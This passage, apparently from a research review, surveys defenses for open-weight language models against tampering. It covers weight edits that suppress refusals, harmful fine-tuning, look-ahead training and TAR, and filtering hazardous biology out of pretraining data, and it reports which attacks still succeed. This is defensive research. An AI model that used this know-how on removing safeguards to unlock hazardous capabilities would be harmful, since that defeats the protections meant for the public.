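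*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reaches the same conclusion with three other models, including a small Llama model with a self-destruction defense and a model whose developers built in safety during pretraining. Harmful responses increased substantially when tests used malicious instructions or suppressed refusals inside the model. The paper recommends separate tests for attacks through prompts, internal representations and weights.

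Kuo and colleagues also tried to defend against the weight edit by simulating it during training, much as look-ahead defenses simulate fine-tuning. On the Llama model with 8 billion weights, this reduced the edit's success from 99% to 65% but gave no protection against fine-tuning. Adding the new training to TAR reduced success to 67% for the edit and 43% for fine-tuning, which still left the model far from safe.

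### Removing knowledge before training

In the first version of their paper, Zloczower and colleagues conjecture that defenses keep failing because an adaptive attacker will find a way to unlock any harmful capability that a released model still contains. If so, lasting protection may require removing the capability, which they consider prohibitively difficult at present.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the capability from forming. They removed texts about hazardous biology from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. An automatic filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In the other version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase of training and restored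 some of them. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

The filtered models knew much less about hazardous biology than an unfiltered one, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also substantially resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over as many as 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that this was more than ten times the resistance of the defenses they compared that were applied after the main training, which were circuit breakers with and without training against disturbances to the model's activations. They left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate to train.

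This test was far longer than most, but it took far less computation than training a new model. The models had originally trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as in the longest attack. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per weight per token, which gives about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations for the attack. One data-center processor performing 400 trillion operations per second would finish the attack in about nine hours, but would need almost two years for the original training. Many attackers could run a much longer attack than the one in the paper if they had enough suitable text.

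Filtering also suits some harms better than others. Advice on biological weapons depends on specialized knowledge that a developer can try to leave out of the training data. Writing abusive messages takes little more than ordinary language ability, so there is no comparable body of text to remove. A developer also has to decide on the filter before training, since applying it to a finished model would mean retraining from scratch.

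The most direct way to attack a model that lacks harmful knowledge is to supply that knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant information in the prompt, as a search tool might, models trained on filtered data could use it. Adding circuit breakers helped against this attack. But none of the defenses the researchers tested, with or without filtering, withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt.
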